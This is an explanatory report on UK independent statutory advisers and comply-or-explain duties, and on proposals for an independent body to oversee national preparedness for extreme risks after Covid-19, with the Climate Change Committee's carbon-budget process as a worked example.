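# Independent statutory advisers with comply-or-explain duties as a model for extreme-risk oversight

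## What is an independent statutory adviser, and what does comply or explain require?

An independent statutory adviser is a public body that Parliament sets up by law to assess a problem and advise on it, with no power to set or enforce policy. Two prominent UK examples are the Climate Change Committee (CCC), which advises the UK and devolved governments on emissions targets and reports to Parliament on progress towards them, and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official economic and fiscal forecasts. The National Infrastructure Commission (NIC) advised on long-term infrastructure from 2015 to 2025 but never had a statutory basis.

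Ministers do not have to obey independent statutory advisers. The Climate Change Committee cannot close a power station, and the Office for Budget Responsibility cannot stop a tax cut. The usual explanation for their influence is that the law lets them see government information and publish their findings, and ministers then owe a public answer. In the best-known form of that obligation, comply or explain, the body that receives the advice must follow it or publish its reasons for not doing so. The adviser then relies on MPs to press ministers on the answer, journalists to quote it, and sometimes on judges, investors and voters.

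Several proposals would extend this arrangement to extreme risks. These are national or global harms, such as a severe pandemic, that are too rare for ordinary experience to guide preparation.

### Neighbouring institutions

An independent statutory adviser gives its advice to the government and cannot fine anyone, whereas a regulator such as the Financial Conduct Authority has powers over the firms it oversees, including the power to fine them. The parliamentary committee report covered in WiredGov's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* described the OBR as a referee that checks whether the government has kept its own rules, and said ministers are free to disagree with the result. Politicians sometimes talk as if the OBR policed them, which the report called misguided.

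Auditors have similar independence. Under the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, has "complete discretion" over how to do the job. But that job mostly concerns money that departments have already spent, while an adviser on prevention has to judge preparations for events that have not happened.

Parliamentary committees can look ahead, and by convention the government replies to their reports within two months. The Treasury Committee's *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel as Chair* (2026), on the choice of a new head for the OBR, was published on 16 July, with a response due by 16 September. But committees have little capacity for technical work that runs for years, and some exist for a single inquiry. In October 2020 the House of Lords appointed a committee of this kind on risk assessment and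 risk planning, which published its findings in December 2021. The committee received 99 pieces of written evidence and heard 85 witnesses over 29 sessions, according to CSIC, a Cambridge infrastructure research centre whose founding head was a member. Such a committee disbands once it has reported, so it cannot check each year what ministers have done.

The remaining option is an internal government unit, which has permanence, staff and access to secrets. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat was the Cabinet Office unit responsible for emergency planning. Its director told the Lords committee that other governments regarded the UK's national security risk assessment as a gold standard. The peer who opened the Lords debate on the committee's report (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2023) contrasted that remark with the outcome. Planners had put a pandemic in the top tier of risks but expected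 influenza, and they thought a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people. About 211,000 had died by the time of the debate. An outside body might well have made the same mistake, but the unit worked for the ministers whose preparations were in question, and no law obliged those ministers to answer anyone who doubted the figure.

### Why ministers underinvest in prevention

A minister who pays for a vaccine stockpile or a flood barrier bears the cost at once, in higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. The benefit comes years later, probably under a successor, and may be invisible if the measure works. One speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) complained that British risk planning had rarely covered more than the next two years and was biased against low-likelihood, high-impact risks. The same speaker cited Lord Harris of Haringey, chair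 of the National Preparedness Commission, who had questioned whether short parliamentary terms and ministerial postings allow proper thought about risk.

The classic evidence that elections make this worse comes from the United States. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) used data on disasters, government spending and election returns. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, although the paper estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. A newer article, *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, disputes the interpretation that voters do not care about prevention. It measured preferences directly and found strong support for prevention and for candidates who pursue it. The support held up against counterarguments, and people would accept higher taxes or less disaster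 relief to pay for prevention.

These results can both be true. One concerns how people voted and the other what they said they preferred, and a voter who favours prevention but cannot tell whether a given programme worked may still reward the relief they can see. Politicians' beliefs also matter, since a minister who expects voters to punish prevention spending will underspend even if they would not. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) quotes one of the newer article's authors, who told officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation of the losses it would avert. An independent adviser could plausibly help meet all three conditions, because a minister's assurance that money is well spent is more credible when somebody outside the government confirms it.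 Neither study tested that inference, and both concern Americans.

### The four working parts

The model has four parts: legal independence, access to information, a published assessment and a required answer from the government.

Independence matters because readers need to be able to trust the assessment. The OBR has complete discretion over its methods, judgements and the content of its publications, so the Treasury cannot rewrite a forecast it dislikes. The OBR's stated aim, in its annual report for 2025–26, is for people to trust that its forecasts rest on professional judgement and not on "political considerations or wishful thinking". A founding Act also gives an adviser some protection, because a government that wants to abolish it must normally go back to Parliament. Advisers are never completely independent, however. Most have a sponsor department, the ministry that funds a public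 body and usually runs its appointments. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, for example, appoints the CCC members who advise on emissions.

Access to information lets the adviser rely on more than the government's public statements. Under section 9 of the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, the OBR has a right to all the government information it may reasonably require for its main duty, and it can demand explanations from the officials who hold it. The right is subject to any other law that restricts disclosure. That exception rarely matters much for a budget forecast, but it could matter a great deal for a risk that ministers assess partly from intelligence.

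When an adviser publishes its own reports, ministers don't control their timing or wording. The OBR must publish its reports, lay them before Parliament and send them to the Treasury. The CCC must lay a report before Parliament every year under the section of the Climate Change Act headed *Reports on progress*. A minister can keep a private memorandum secret and ignore it, so an adviser with full access but no right to publish would function as an internal unit.

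The difference between a statutory adviser and a good think tank is that the government must answer the adviser by a set date. Critics can then compare the written reply with the advice and, a year later, with what has happened since. Laws vary greatly in how much the reply must contain.

### Where comply or explain came from

The comply-or-explain rule comes from company governance. In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury. Cambridge Judge Business School traces the decision to the sudden collapse of two companies, the wallpaper group Coloroll and the Polly Peck consortium, whose published accounts had looked healthy.

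The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) contained a Code of Best Practice for company boards. No law obliged companies to follow the Code, but a listed company had to state in its annual report whether it complied, and to identify and explain each area in which it did not. The committee preferred this to legislation because it thought a statute would set a minimum standard and tempt boards to follow its letter rather than its spirit. It also warned that legislation would probably follow if companies did not cooperate.

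Several checks supported the requirement to explain. The Stock Exchange made the statement a condition of listing and could publish a formal censure of a company that failed to provide it. Auditors were to review the parts of each statement that they could verify objectively. The committee relied most on shareholders, who could press a board if its reasons did not satisfy them.

*A Review of Compliance with Cadbury* found very high adherence to the Code in the early research, and Cadbury gave the disclosure rule much of the credit. But high adherence is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks, because by the committee's own account the Code closely reflected existing best practice, so many companies had little to change. The first essay in the Financial Reporting Council's collection on the rule, *Comply or Explain 20th Anniversary of the UK Corporate Governance Code*, is titled "Comply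 or just explain?" The obvious worry is that explaining may be easier than complying.

Some of the conditions that support comply or explain in companies are missing in government. Companies knew the Code in advance, while an adviser's recommendations to ministers may be new every year and may cost billions. No auditor checks a minister's explanation before it is published. Parliament is the closest equivalent to shareholders, but the government usually has a majority there.

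### Three strengths of duty

The weakest version is a duty to respond, which requires a published answer but no reasons for each departure from the advice. Ministers have this duty for the CCC's annual progress report. *The Committee on Climate Change*, the part of the Climate Change Act that governs the adviser, requires the minister to lay before Parliament a response to "the points raised", normally by 15 October. A response that describes existing policy at length but skips an awkward recommendation may still meet this requirement.

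A duty to give reasons is harder to evade because it attaches to a particular decision. Section 9 of the *Climate Change Act 2008* imposes one for carbon budgets, the legal caps on UK emissions over five years. A minister who sets a budget at a different level from the one the CCC recommended must publish the reasons. The recommendation and the decision are both numbers, so anyone can see whether the duty applies.

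Wales goes further, at least in law. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review how far a public body is safeguarding the ability of future generations to meet their needs, and can require information for the review. Under the Act's chapter on *The Commissioner's functions*, a body that receives a recommendation from a review "must take all reasonable steps" to follow it, unless the body is satisfied that it has good reason not to or decides on a different course of action. A body that relies on either exception must publish its response, with its reasons and any alternative it proposes.

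Here the body is expected to follow the advice by default and has to justify departing from it. The explanatory notes, *Sections 20 to 22*, confirm that the body itself decides whether its reason is good enough. If it chooses an alternative, it has to publish its reason, but the reason does not have to be a good one. The duty covers only recommendations that come out of a formal review, not the Commissioner's general advice or the Future Generations report that appears before each Welsh election.

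### Two versions from finance

Financial stability is a closer match to extreme risk than climate policy, since financial crises are infrequent, very costly and hard to foresee. According to a UK government memorandum, the Financial Services Act 2012 followed the 2008 crisis and created the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee to protect the financial system as a whole, alongside separate regulators for prudential supervision and for conduct. The Committee is more than an adviser, because it can give those regulators binding directions on certain matters. It can also make recommendations to them, and section 9Q of the *Bank of England Act 1998* lets it choose to do so on comply-or-explain terms. The regulators must then act on the recommendation as soon as reasonably practicable, or notify the Committee in writing how far they have not done so and why. Section 9Q does not itself require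 anyone to publish that notice.

The Committee may also make recommendations to the Treasury under section 9P, but that section does not require the Treasury to follow them, give reasons or reply. The Committee, however, must respond to the Treasury's annual recommendations and give reasons if it proposes not to follow them, according to the Bank of England's *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*. Parliament therefore applied comply or explain to regulators but not to the Treasury, which makes the Committee an awkward precedent for a body whose purpose would be to get answers from ministers.

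The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which the European Union set up in 2010, has no binding powers, but it issues warnings and recommendations to member states, supervisors and the Union itself. Each recommendation includes a timeline for the response. Under Article 17 of the ESRB's founding *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010*, recipients of a recommendation must report what they have done to the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB, and must "substantiate any inaction". The ESRB calls this "act or explain" on its *Recommendations* page.

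The ESRB then judges the explanation, a step with no counterpart in the British and Welsh duties described above. If it decides that the justification is inadequate, it informs the Parliament and the Council, and if the recommendation was public, the Parliament may invite the ESRB's chair to present that decision. The whole exchange can also be confidential, because the ESRB's board decides case by case, by a two-thirds majority, whether to publish a recommendation. One weakness is that the board includes national central bank governors and the heads of the European supervisory authorities, and they or their institutions are often the ones who must give the explanation.

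### How loosely the label fits the UK bodies

The duties attached to the CCC, the OBR and the NIC differ in content and in legal force. People who propose a new adviser modelled on these bodies can easily assume, mistakenly, that all three worked by comply or explain.

| Advice | What the government owes | Source of the obligation |
|---|---|---|
| CCC: level of a carbon budget | Published reasons if it sets a different level | Act of Parliament |
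| CCC: annual progress report | A response to the points raised | Act of Parliament |
| OBR: economic and fiscal forecasts | An explanation to Parliament if it disagrees | Treasury charter |
| OBR: annual sustainability report | A response within a year | Treasury charter |
| NIC: recommendations | Acceptance or rejection, with reasons for disagreement, within a year at most | Government charter, with no Act behind it |

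The OBR fits the label worst, because it gives ministers almost nothing to comply with. It is not allowed to consider what alternative policies would achieve, and it says it does not assess whether the government's policies are sensible. The government's promise to explain any disagreement with the OBR's forecasts appears in HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), which the 2011 Act requires but the Treasury writes and can revise.

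Of the three, the NIC received the fullest commitment from government. In the UK government's *Charter for the National Infrastructure Commission*, ministers promised to say clearly whether they accepted or rejected each recommendation, to give reasons for any disagreement and, where appropriate, to offer another way of meeting the need. They had earlier promised, in the UK government's *Government underlines its commitment to establish the National Infrastructure Commission*, to put the NIC into primary legislation and make a response to all its recommendations mandatory. They never did, and the NIC spent most of its life as an executive agency of the Treasury.

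## Who has proposed such a body for extreme risks, and what did governments reply?

Covid-19 prompted several proposals for an outside body to check how well the UK prepares for extreme risks. The proposals carefully set out what the body would examine, but contain much less about what duties ministers would have towards it.

### Three lines of defence

Large companies, especially in finance, often split risk management three ways. Managers handle the risks in their own areas day to day, a central risk office oversees them, and independent auditors check the work of both. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, adapted this model for government in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk* (Ord, 2021). He recommended eight new units inside departments, a chief risk officer to oversee them, and a National Extreme Risks Institute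 outside government.

Ord argued partly from the size of the danger. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe, one from which there could be no recovery, at about one in six over the next century, including 1 in 10 from artificial intelligence whose aims conflict with human ones, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. He acknowledged that these estimates are rough, and the case for new institutions does not need them. It is better supported by a finding he took from two Cambridge researchers, Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, that the UK had no set process, body of expertise or oversight mechanism to ensure that departments' risk plans were adequate.

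Each unit would have two to six civil servants. The one for biological security would probably sit in the health department and work on problems such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The chief risk officer could assign a risk to a minister and hold that minister to account for dealing with it. The Institute would audit the arrangement and send recommendations to the chief risk officer, who would be responsible for carrying them out. The Institute would be a separate legal entity, free to raise its own money, and its head would chair a committee to which the chief risk officer reported.

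Ord costed all this at £8.26 million a year. Staff and offices account for £4.12 million: £2.08 million for the units, just under £1 million for the chief risk officer's team and £1.02 million for the Institute. The other £4.14 million would pay for initial projects, more than half of it for work on artificial intelligence. The estimate covers a minimal version and excludes some potentially expensive ideas, such as genetic sequencing of samples from NHS patients whose illness doctors cannot identify. Only six of the independent Institute's 13 employees would be subject experts, so a single biosecurity specialist would have to review the work of a six-person government unit.

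In *Three lines of defence*, his written evidence to the Lords committee on risk planning, Ord instead gave the central job to a deputy national security adviser. That official would also take charge of the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's classified ranking of national risks. Ord added that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million. Donors could protect the Institute from Treasury cuts, but they might care about some risks more than others, and a department that disliked an audit would quickly point this out.

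Ord later restated the model with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and Angus Mercer of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. In CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, they again proposed a chief risk officer and insisted on a clear distinction between that officer and the Institute. The officer would oversee departments, and the Institute would give a second opinion on whether the oversight worked. They hoped this would counter the tendency to panic after a crisis and later neglect the risk. They also wanted other countries to adopt the model, with chief risk officers meeting annually to compare assessments.

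### The Lords committee's Office for Preparedness and Resilience

The Lords committee heard a similar complaint about unchecked plans. The director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat said the secretariat supported departments but did not audit them, which the director called "carrot rather than stick". Several witnesses wanted an outside body, and one wanted it to hold the government to account every year on whether it had acted on the body's recommendations. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister, warned that a minister for resilience would be no substitute, because such a minister would never be senior enough to make the Chancellor and the Prime Minister put a hypothetical disaster ahead of a current problem.

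*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, recommended creating an Office for Preparedness and Resilience. Under a new Government Chief Risk Officer, the office would be a non-departmental body, meaning one that works at a distance from ministries. It would set standards of preparation, audit departments against them, investigate failures to invest and estimate what those failures had cost. An expert council would challenge its work, and a digital library would preserve the lessons of past exercises and emergencies. The committee also wanted a yearly debate in each House and a new joint committee of MPs and peers with access to the classified risk assessment.

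This design gave one body both the chief risk officer's oversight role and the independent audit, which Ord had kept separate. Combining them would be simpler and probably cheaper. But an office that writes the standards is badly placed to notice that they are the wrong ones, and a failure of that kind, planning for the wrong pandemic, had prompted much of the concern.

Ministers took three and a half months to reply, rather than the conventional two. In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), they agreed "with the principle" of stronger accountability and promised to consider the Office further after a review of crisis capabilities and the Covid-19 Inquiry had finished. They also pointed out that a Treasury team was already improving risk management across government, that officials would pilot new standards for emergency preparedness, and that the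 Royal Academy of Engineering had carried out a "semi-independent" review of the risk assessment.

The committee had also asked for a target for spending on resilience, based on the capabilities the new Office judged necessary. The government agreed with the principle of investing in resilience and promised further work, but set no target. Both answers would probably satisfy a duty to respond, but they would not satisfy a duty to comply or explain, because in each case ministers neither accepted the recommendation nor gave a reason for rejecting it.

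In a Lords debate on 12 January 2023, five months before the Covid-19 Inquiry's first public hearing, the Cabinet Office minister Baroness Neville-Rolfe said the government had chosen not to establish a new body, according to Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). She said ministers were following the spirit of the recommendation by other means. They had appointed a head of resilience, created a resilience directorate in the Cabinet Office and promised Parliament an annual statement on civil emergency risks and the government's performance. She also said the government had accepted nearly all the committee's recommendations in whole or in part, a count that can obscure the rejection of the main institutional proposal.

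Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary who had sat on the committee, asked whether ministers had considered something like the Climate Change Committee. In his speech, recorded in Parallel Parliament, he described an independent statutory body with the power to report to Parliament. He thought its reports would help members scrutinise the promised annual statement, in which ministers would report on their own work. Neville-Rolfe replied that the existing committee system was the most effective way to hold departments to account.

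Browne also cited the National Security Council subcommittee on threats, hazards and resilience, which the government suspended in July 2019, about six months before Covid-19 reached the UK, and later replaced. He asked how ministers would protect the new structures from a similar decision. A founding Act is one answer, since a Prime Minister can reorganise Cabinet committees without consulting anyone. Another member of the committee, Lord Clement-Jones, objected in a speech, also reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the resilience directorate seemed to have no "teeth" to challenge departments.

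### The Covid-19 Inquiry's statutory body

Baroness Hallett, the retired Court of Appeal judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, went further than the Lords committee. The Inquiry's first report, *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), recommended that Parliament create a UK-wide independent body for "whole-system" civil emergencies, meaning those that affect every part of government and society.

Besides the focus on influenza, she criticised a pandemic strategy dating from 2011 and how little attention officials had paid to large-scale testing and contact tracing. The argument for a new body depends on a different failure: nobody had the job of noticing such problems. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat did not know how well prepared departments were. Its standards for local emergency planners were voluntary, and those for pandemic influenza first appeared in December 2019. Officials had dropped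 a national survey of local capabilities after 2017 without a clear replacement. Public Health England, then the national public health agency, had planned only for outbreaks of a few hundred cases.

Even known problems remained unsolved when Covid-19 arrived. In 2016 the government ran Exercise Cygnus, a simulated influenza pandemic. The Welsh group responsible for acting on the exercise's lessons completed 15 actions before Covid-19 but left seven unfinished, including arrangements to protect adult social care. An adviser could have been useful without predicting a coronavirus, by publishing a list of unfinished actions every year.

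Hallett concluded that the system could not reform itself, partly because of the language that witnesses used after the pandemic. They described unfinished work as "in flight" and abandoned work as "de-prioritised", which suggested to her that the system was either unaware of its flaws or unwilling to admit them. She made a similar complaint about the resilience framework that ministers had published in December 2022. In it they promised to develop action plans and assurance frameworks, but the promises were too vague for anyone to judge later whether the government had kept them.

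Hallett's report also shows that assessments made independently of government can be wrong. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which compared countries' readiness for outbreaks, ranked the UK second in the world overall and first for rapid response. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 struck, recalled being assured that the country was among the best placed to respond. A new body would have to inspect what departments could actually do, and Hallett's proposal does at least include an assessment of preparedness across the UK.

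The body would also give strategic advice to the UK government and the devolved administrations, and recommend the capacity needed for future emergencies. It would consult voluntary groups and directors of public health about protecting vulnerable people. Ministers from all four governments would sponsor it jointly, and each could commission advice from it. Hallett wanted an interim, non-statutory version within 12 months of her report, by July 2025. For whole-system emergencies, she separately recommended abolishing the "lead government department" model, under which one ministry leads planning for each risk.

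The government replied in January 2025 and offered other measures instead of the body. In July, the month of Hallett's deadline, it published a Resilience Action Plan. One critic told Parliament that the plan kept the lead department system and left the Cabinet Office with a central but supporting role, and feared an uneven response in which nobody took charge (Westminster Brief, *Government Resilience Action Plan*). No Act has since created the body that Hallett recommended.

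### Would ministers have to answer?

| Proposal | Legal basis | Powers | Reports to | Cost | Duty on ministers to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: National Extreme Risks Institute | Independent legal entity | Audit and advice | Chief risk officer | £1.02 million a year, in a package of £8.26 million | None in the Institute's design |
| Lords committee: Office for Preparedness and Resilience | Non-departmental body | Standards, audit and research | Parliament, in reports signed off by ministers | No figure in the recommendation | Parliamentary debate, but no required answer |
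| Lord Browne, in Parallel Parliament: body like the Climate Change Committee | Act of Parliament | Expertise and scrutiny | Parliament | No figure | Not specified |
| Hallett: UK-wide statutory body | Act of Parliament | Assessment, advice and recommendations | Ministers in four governments | No figure in the recommendation | None in the recommendation that creates the body |

None of these proposals includes a comply-or-explain duty. Lord Browne came closest by asking about a structure similar to the Climate Change Committee, whose advice on carbon budgets carries such a duty, but he did not mention the duty itself. Copying it would be difficult because there is no single agreed number for preparedness that a minister could be seen to depart from.

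Ord relied on pressure inside government. His chief risk officer would hold ministers to account and would have to implement the Institute's recommendations, which on paper is stronger than a duty to explain. But an official can do this only while the Prime Minister and the Cabinet Secretary approve. Ord recognised the problem and wrote that the post needed "substantial clout", which a law cannot guarantee. He also did not say that the Institute must publish what it sends to the chief risk officer, so a minister could reject a recommendation without the public hearing of it.

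The Lords committee wanted the annual reports to be public, but said ministers should sign them off before Parliament debated them. "Sign off" is ambiguous, and anyone drafting a bill from the recommendation would have to choose a meaning. If it means approving the text, departments could soften an audit of their own work, which the Treasury cannot do to an OBR forecast. If it means only acknowledging the findings, the signature might become a weak form of response.

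Hallett's body would have the strongest legal basis of the three detailed designs, but it would be accountable to the ministers whose preparations it assessed. Her recommendation does not require it to lay its findings before Parliament, whereas the Climate Change Committee must do so. She separately recommended that each government report to its legislature on preparedness at least every three years. Those reports could include a required response to the body's findings, but a wait of up to three years would be too long for an urgent problem such as an empty stockpile.

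In New Zealand, the researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have argued for a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, who would answer to Parliament rather than to the government of the day. That would help make the commissioner independent, but it would not by itself oblige ministers to reply.

### The government's case for keeping responsibility in departments

Ministers' main objection is about accountability. The Cabinet Office warned in 2022 that a new body might unintentionally weaken the accountability of those most responsible for managing risk. Under the lead department model, the health secretary answers for pandemic planning and cannot blame an outside office for missing a problem. In the debate recorded by Hansard, Neville-Rolfe said the department that owns a risk is also responsible for ensuring investment against it. Witnesses before the Lords committee agreed that the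 lead department principle was sound, and some called it the simplest way to allocate responsibility.

This objection has some merit. A department that receives a favourable audit may stop looking for faults, and after a disaster its minister would certainly quote the audit. The objection is strongest against a chief risk officer who assigns risks to ministers, or an office that sets the standards departments must meet. It is weaker against an adviser who can only publish an assessment, because the minister still makes every decision and has less excuse for not knowing about a problem.

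The model also has a gap that better management within a single department cannot close. Almost every serious risk affects several ministries, and those not responsible for it may fail to plan for it. Charlotte Pickles, director of the think tank Reform, told the Lords committee that the Department for Education, for example, had no pandemic policy of its own. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat could encourage departments to plan together but could not compel them. Oliver Dowden, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the Covid-19 Inquiry that constantly second-guessing matters clearly allocated to departments was a poor use of the central team's resources. That is a reasonable view for a small team, but it means someone else has to check the departments' work.

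Ministers expected parliamentary committees to scrutinise the government's risk plans. The committees' record gives little support for relying on them, at least before Covid-19. Pickles said that Parliament's last report on the risk of a pandemic was more than a decade old, and the Lords committee itself concluded that Parliament had been too passive in scrutinising risk plans. The annual statement gives members a regular chance to ask questions, but without an independent assessment to compare it with, they must rely largely on the government's own account of how well it has prepared.

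## How does the Climate Change Committee put pressure on ministers?

The CCC, which Lord Browne suggested as a model, cannot force ministers to act. LSE's policy brief *The role and influence of the UK's Committee on Climate Change* (2018) concluded that the CCC relies on the political embarrassment its assessments may cause and on the threat of judicial review, in which a court examines whether ministers acted lawfully. The embarrassment depends on the Climate Change Act's timetable, which makes ministers return to the same targets year after year.

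### From the 2050 target to a carbon budget

Section 1 of the *Climate Change Act 2008* obliges the government to cut the UK's net greenhouse gas emissions by a set percentage from 1990 levels by 2050. Parliament raised that percentage from 80% to 100%, or net zero, in 2019. Section 3 requires a minister who wants to change the target to first obtain the CCC's advice and take it into account. Both Houses must also approve the change.

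A target for 2050 puts little pressure on a minister who will have left office decades earlier. Section 4 therefore requires a carbon budget for every five-year period, which the minister must set by 30 June in the twelfth year before the period begins.

Before ministers set a carbon budget, the CCC recommends its level under section 34. It also advises how far the UK should meet the budget by cutting its own emissions rather than using carbon credits, and how much different parts of the economy should contribute. Section 10 requires both the CCC and the minister to consider the economy, the public finances and fuel poverty as well as climate science, so a minister cannot easily dismiss the advice as the work of scientists who ignored the cost.

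The minister must take the advice into account but may set the budget higher or lower. The devolved governments have up to three months to comment, and section 9 of the *Climate Change Act 2008* requires the minister to publish a statement on whether and how the decision reflects their views. The duty to give reasons covers only the level of the budget, so a minister who accepts the recommended level but ignores the advice on carbon credits, or on which industries should cut emissions most, does not have to explain that choice under section 9.

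The budget becomes law only if both Houses approve the minister's order, which they can reject but not amend. After that, section 21 lets a minister alter the budget only if the circumstances behind the original decision have changed significantly.

Ministers have some control over how the CCC works. It must have regard to their guidance and comply with their directions, which can concern its advice on carbon budgets and its progress reports. But section 42 of the *Climate Change Act 2008* does not let them direct the content of any advice or report. A minister could probably tell the CCC to look into a particular question, but could not order it to recommend a looser budget or judge a policy more kindly. Ministers also have less direct control through funding, since the CCC depends on government grants, as a UK Government memorandum on the Act notes, and a smaller grant would limit how much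 it could examine.

### The Seventh Carbon Budget

The most recent carbon budget covers 2038 to 2042. In February 2025 the CCC recommended capping emissions for the period at 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that measures greenhouse gases by the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The cap averages 107 million tonnes a year, compared with 407 million in 2025, and would put emissions 87% below 1990 levels by 2040. The CCC said this would help cut household costs by £1,400, according to Carbon Brief's *Reducing emissions 87% by 2040 would help ‘cut household costs by £1,400’* (2025).

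Ministers had more than a year to form their own view. During that time the Environmental Audit Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, held an inquiry. Its report, *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026), published on 4 March, endorsed the recommended level. On 2 June the energy secretary, Ed Miliband (2026), laid a draft order before Parliament that set the budget at 535 million tonnes. Because this was exactly the CCC's figure, the duty to give reasons did not apply.

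The government replied to the MPs' report on 11 June and accepted their proposals for a debate in the full Commons, three months of parliamentary scrutiny and an annual oral statement, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary papers. But MPs voted on the Seventh Carbon Budget 22 days after they first saw the draft order. The Sixth had received even less attention in 2021, when a small committee of MPs dealt with the order and the full Commons never debated it, according to ECIU's *Analysis*, from a non-profit group that follows UK energy policy.

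Ministers were less willing to publish detailed plans for each sector before the vote. They cited constraints in the Act and the 12 years before the budget begins, and agreed to consider the MPs' suggestions only after Parliament had approved the budget. MPs therefore voted on a total without knowing how the government would meet it. That probably makes a budget easier to pass, because the arguments about boilers, cars and livestock come later.

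The Lords approved the order on 23 June, but peers voted by 61 to 60 to attach a statement of regret that the order would raise energy prices, weaken industry and require fewer livestock. The statement had no legal effect. The only Conservative on UK Parliament's list of votes against it is Lord Deben, who chaired the CCC from 2012 to 2023.

The Commons vote followed on 24 June. Argus Media's *UK to set in law GHG cuts of 87pc over 1990-2042* (2026) reported the result as 332 to 94, while TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) lists 329 MPs in favour and 93 against. On that list, every Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green, Scottish National Party and Plaid Cymru MP who voted supported the order, and every Conservative and Reform UK MP who voted opposed it.

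Published accounts give several dates for the approval. UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026), the official record of the order's progress, confirms that the votes took place on 23 and 24 June. A minister signed the order on 25 June, and it came into force the next day, four days before the legal deadline. Zemo's *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval from Parliament* (2026) is dated 2 June, the day ministers laid the draft, but also mentions the later vote.

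Katie White, the minister who opened the Commons debate, told MPs that the budget was in line with the independent CCC's advice and endorsed by the Environmental Audit Committee, according to Westminster Brief (2026). The advice had put pressure on ministers to choose 535 million tonnes, but it also helped them defend that choice. If they had chosen 600 million tonnes, they would have had to publish their reasons and defend them against the CCC, the audit committee and several opposition parties. It is hard to say how much the advice mattered, because a Labour government committed to net zero might have chosen a similar number anyway.

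### From a number to a plan

Once a budget is law, section 13 requires the minister to prepare policies and proposals that the minister considers will meet it. Section 14 requires the minister to report on them to Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The current report is the Carbon Budget and Growth Delivery Plan of October 2025, which covers the Fourth, Fifth and Sixth Carbon Budgets (2023 to 2037). It replaced a 2023 plan that the High Court had ruled unlawful. If a budget is exceeded, section 19 requires the minister to tell Parliament how later cuts will make up for the excess, but the Act sets no fine.

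The CCC reviews these plans in its annual progress report, which it must normally lay before Parliament and the devolved legislatures by 30 June. Section 36 of the *Climate Change Act 2008* requires it to give its views on progress so far, the further progress needed, and whether the UK is likely to meet its carbon budgets and the 2050 target. In the second year after a budget period ends, the CCC must also assess how the UK met or missed that budget, and has until 15 July to report.

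The 2026 report reached Parliament on 24 June, the day the Commons voted on an emissions cap for 2038 to 2042. In it, the Climate Change Committee (2026) told MPs that the government was not moving fast enough to cut emissions.

### How a progress report grades policy

Much of the report concerns the UK's pledge under the Paris Agreement to cut emissions by at least 68% from 1990 levels by 2030. The pledge is separate from the carbon budgets, and the CCC focuses on it because it is the first UK target in line with net zero. The Fourth and Fifth Carbon Budgets were set before the net zero target, so the UK could meet both and still be behind on net zero. It is well within the Fourth, since emissions in 2025 were already 11% below the yearly average that the budget allows for 2026 and 2027.

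To assess progress towards the 2030 target, the CCC grades the policies that are supposed to deliver the emissions cuts in the government's plan. It considers what is happening in practice, such as sales of electric vans, as well as what ministers have promised. It then adds up the cuts in each of the four grades. A fifth category contains cuts that the target requires but the plan does not include.

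| Grade | Meaning | Share of cuts required for 2030 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible plans | Funding, timelines and other necessary conditions are in place | 44% | Renewable electricity, electric vehicles, low-carbon heating in new homes |
| Some risks | Plans may need some adjustment | 15% | Heavy goods vehicles, peatland restoration, less landfill waste |
| Significant risks | Plans are still in development or need more work | 19% | Scunthorpe steelworks, farming, home heating beyond existing grant schemes |
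| Insufficient plans | Plans are missing, clearly inadequate or unfunded | 4% | Heating in public buildings and low-income homes, much of industrial electrification |
| Not covered | The government's plan contains no policy for these cuts | 17% | More electric vehicles and heat pumps could fill the gap |

The shares add up to 99% because of rounding. They measure emissions cuts rather than numbers of policies, so a large wind programme counts for far more than a small grant scheme. Policies in the top two grades would cut emissions to 356 million tonnes in 2030, or 60% below 1990 levels on the pledge's measure. The target is 291 million, which leaves a gap of about 64 million tonnes.

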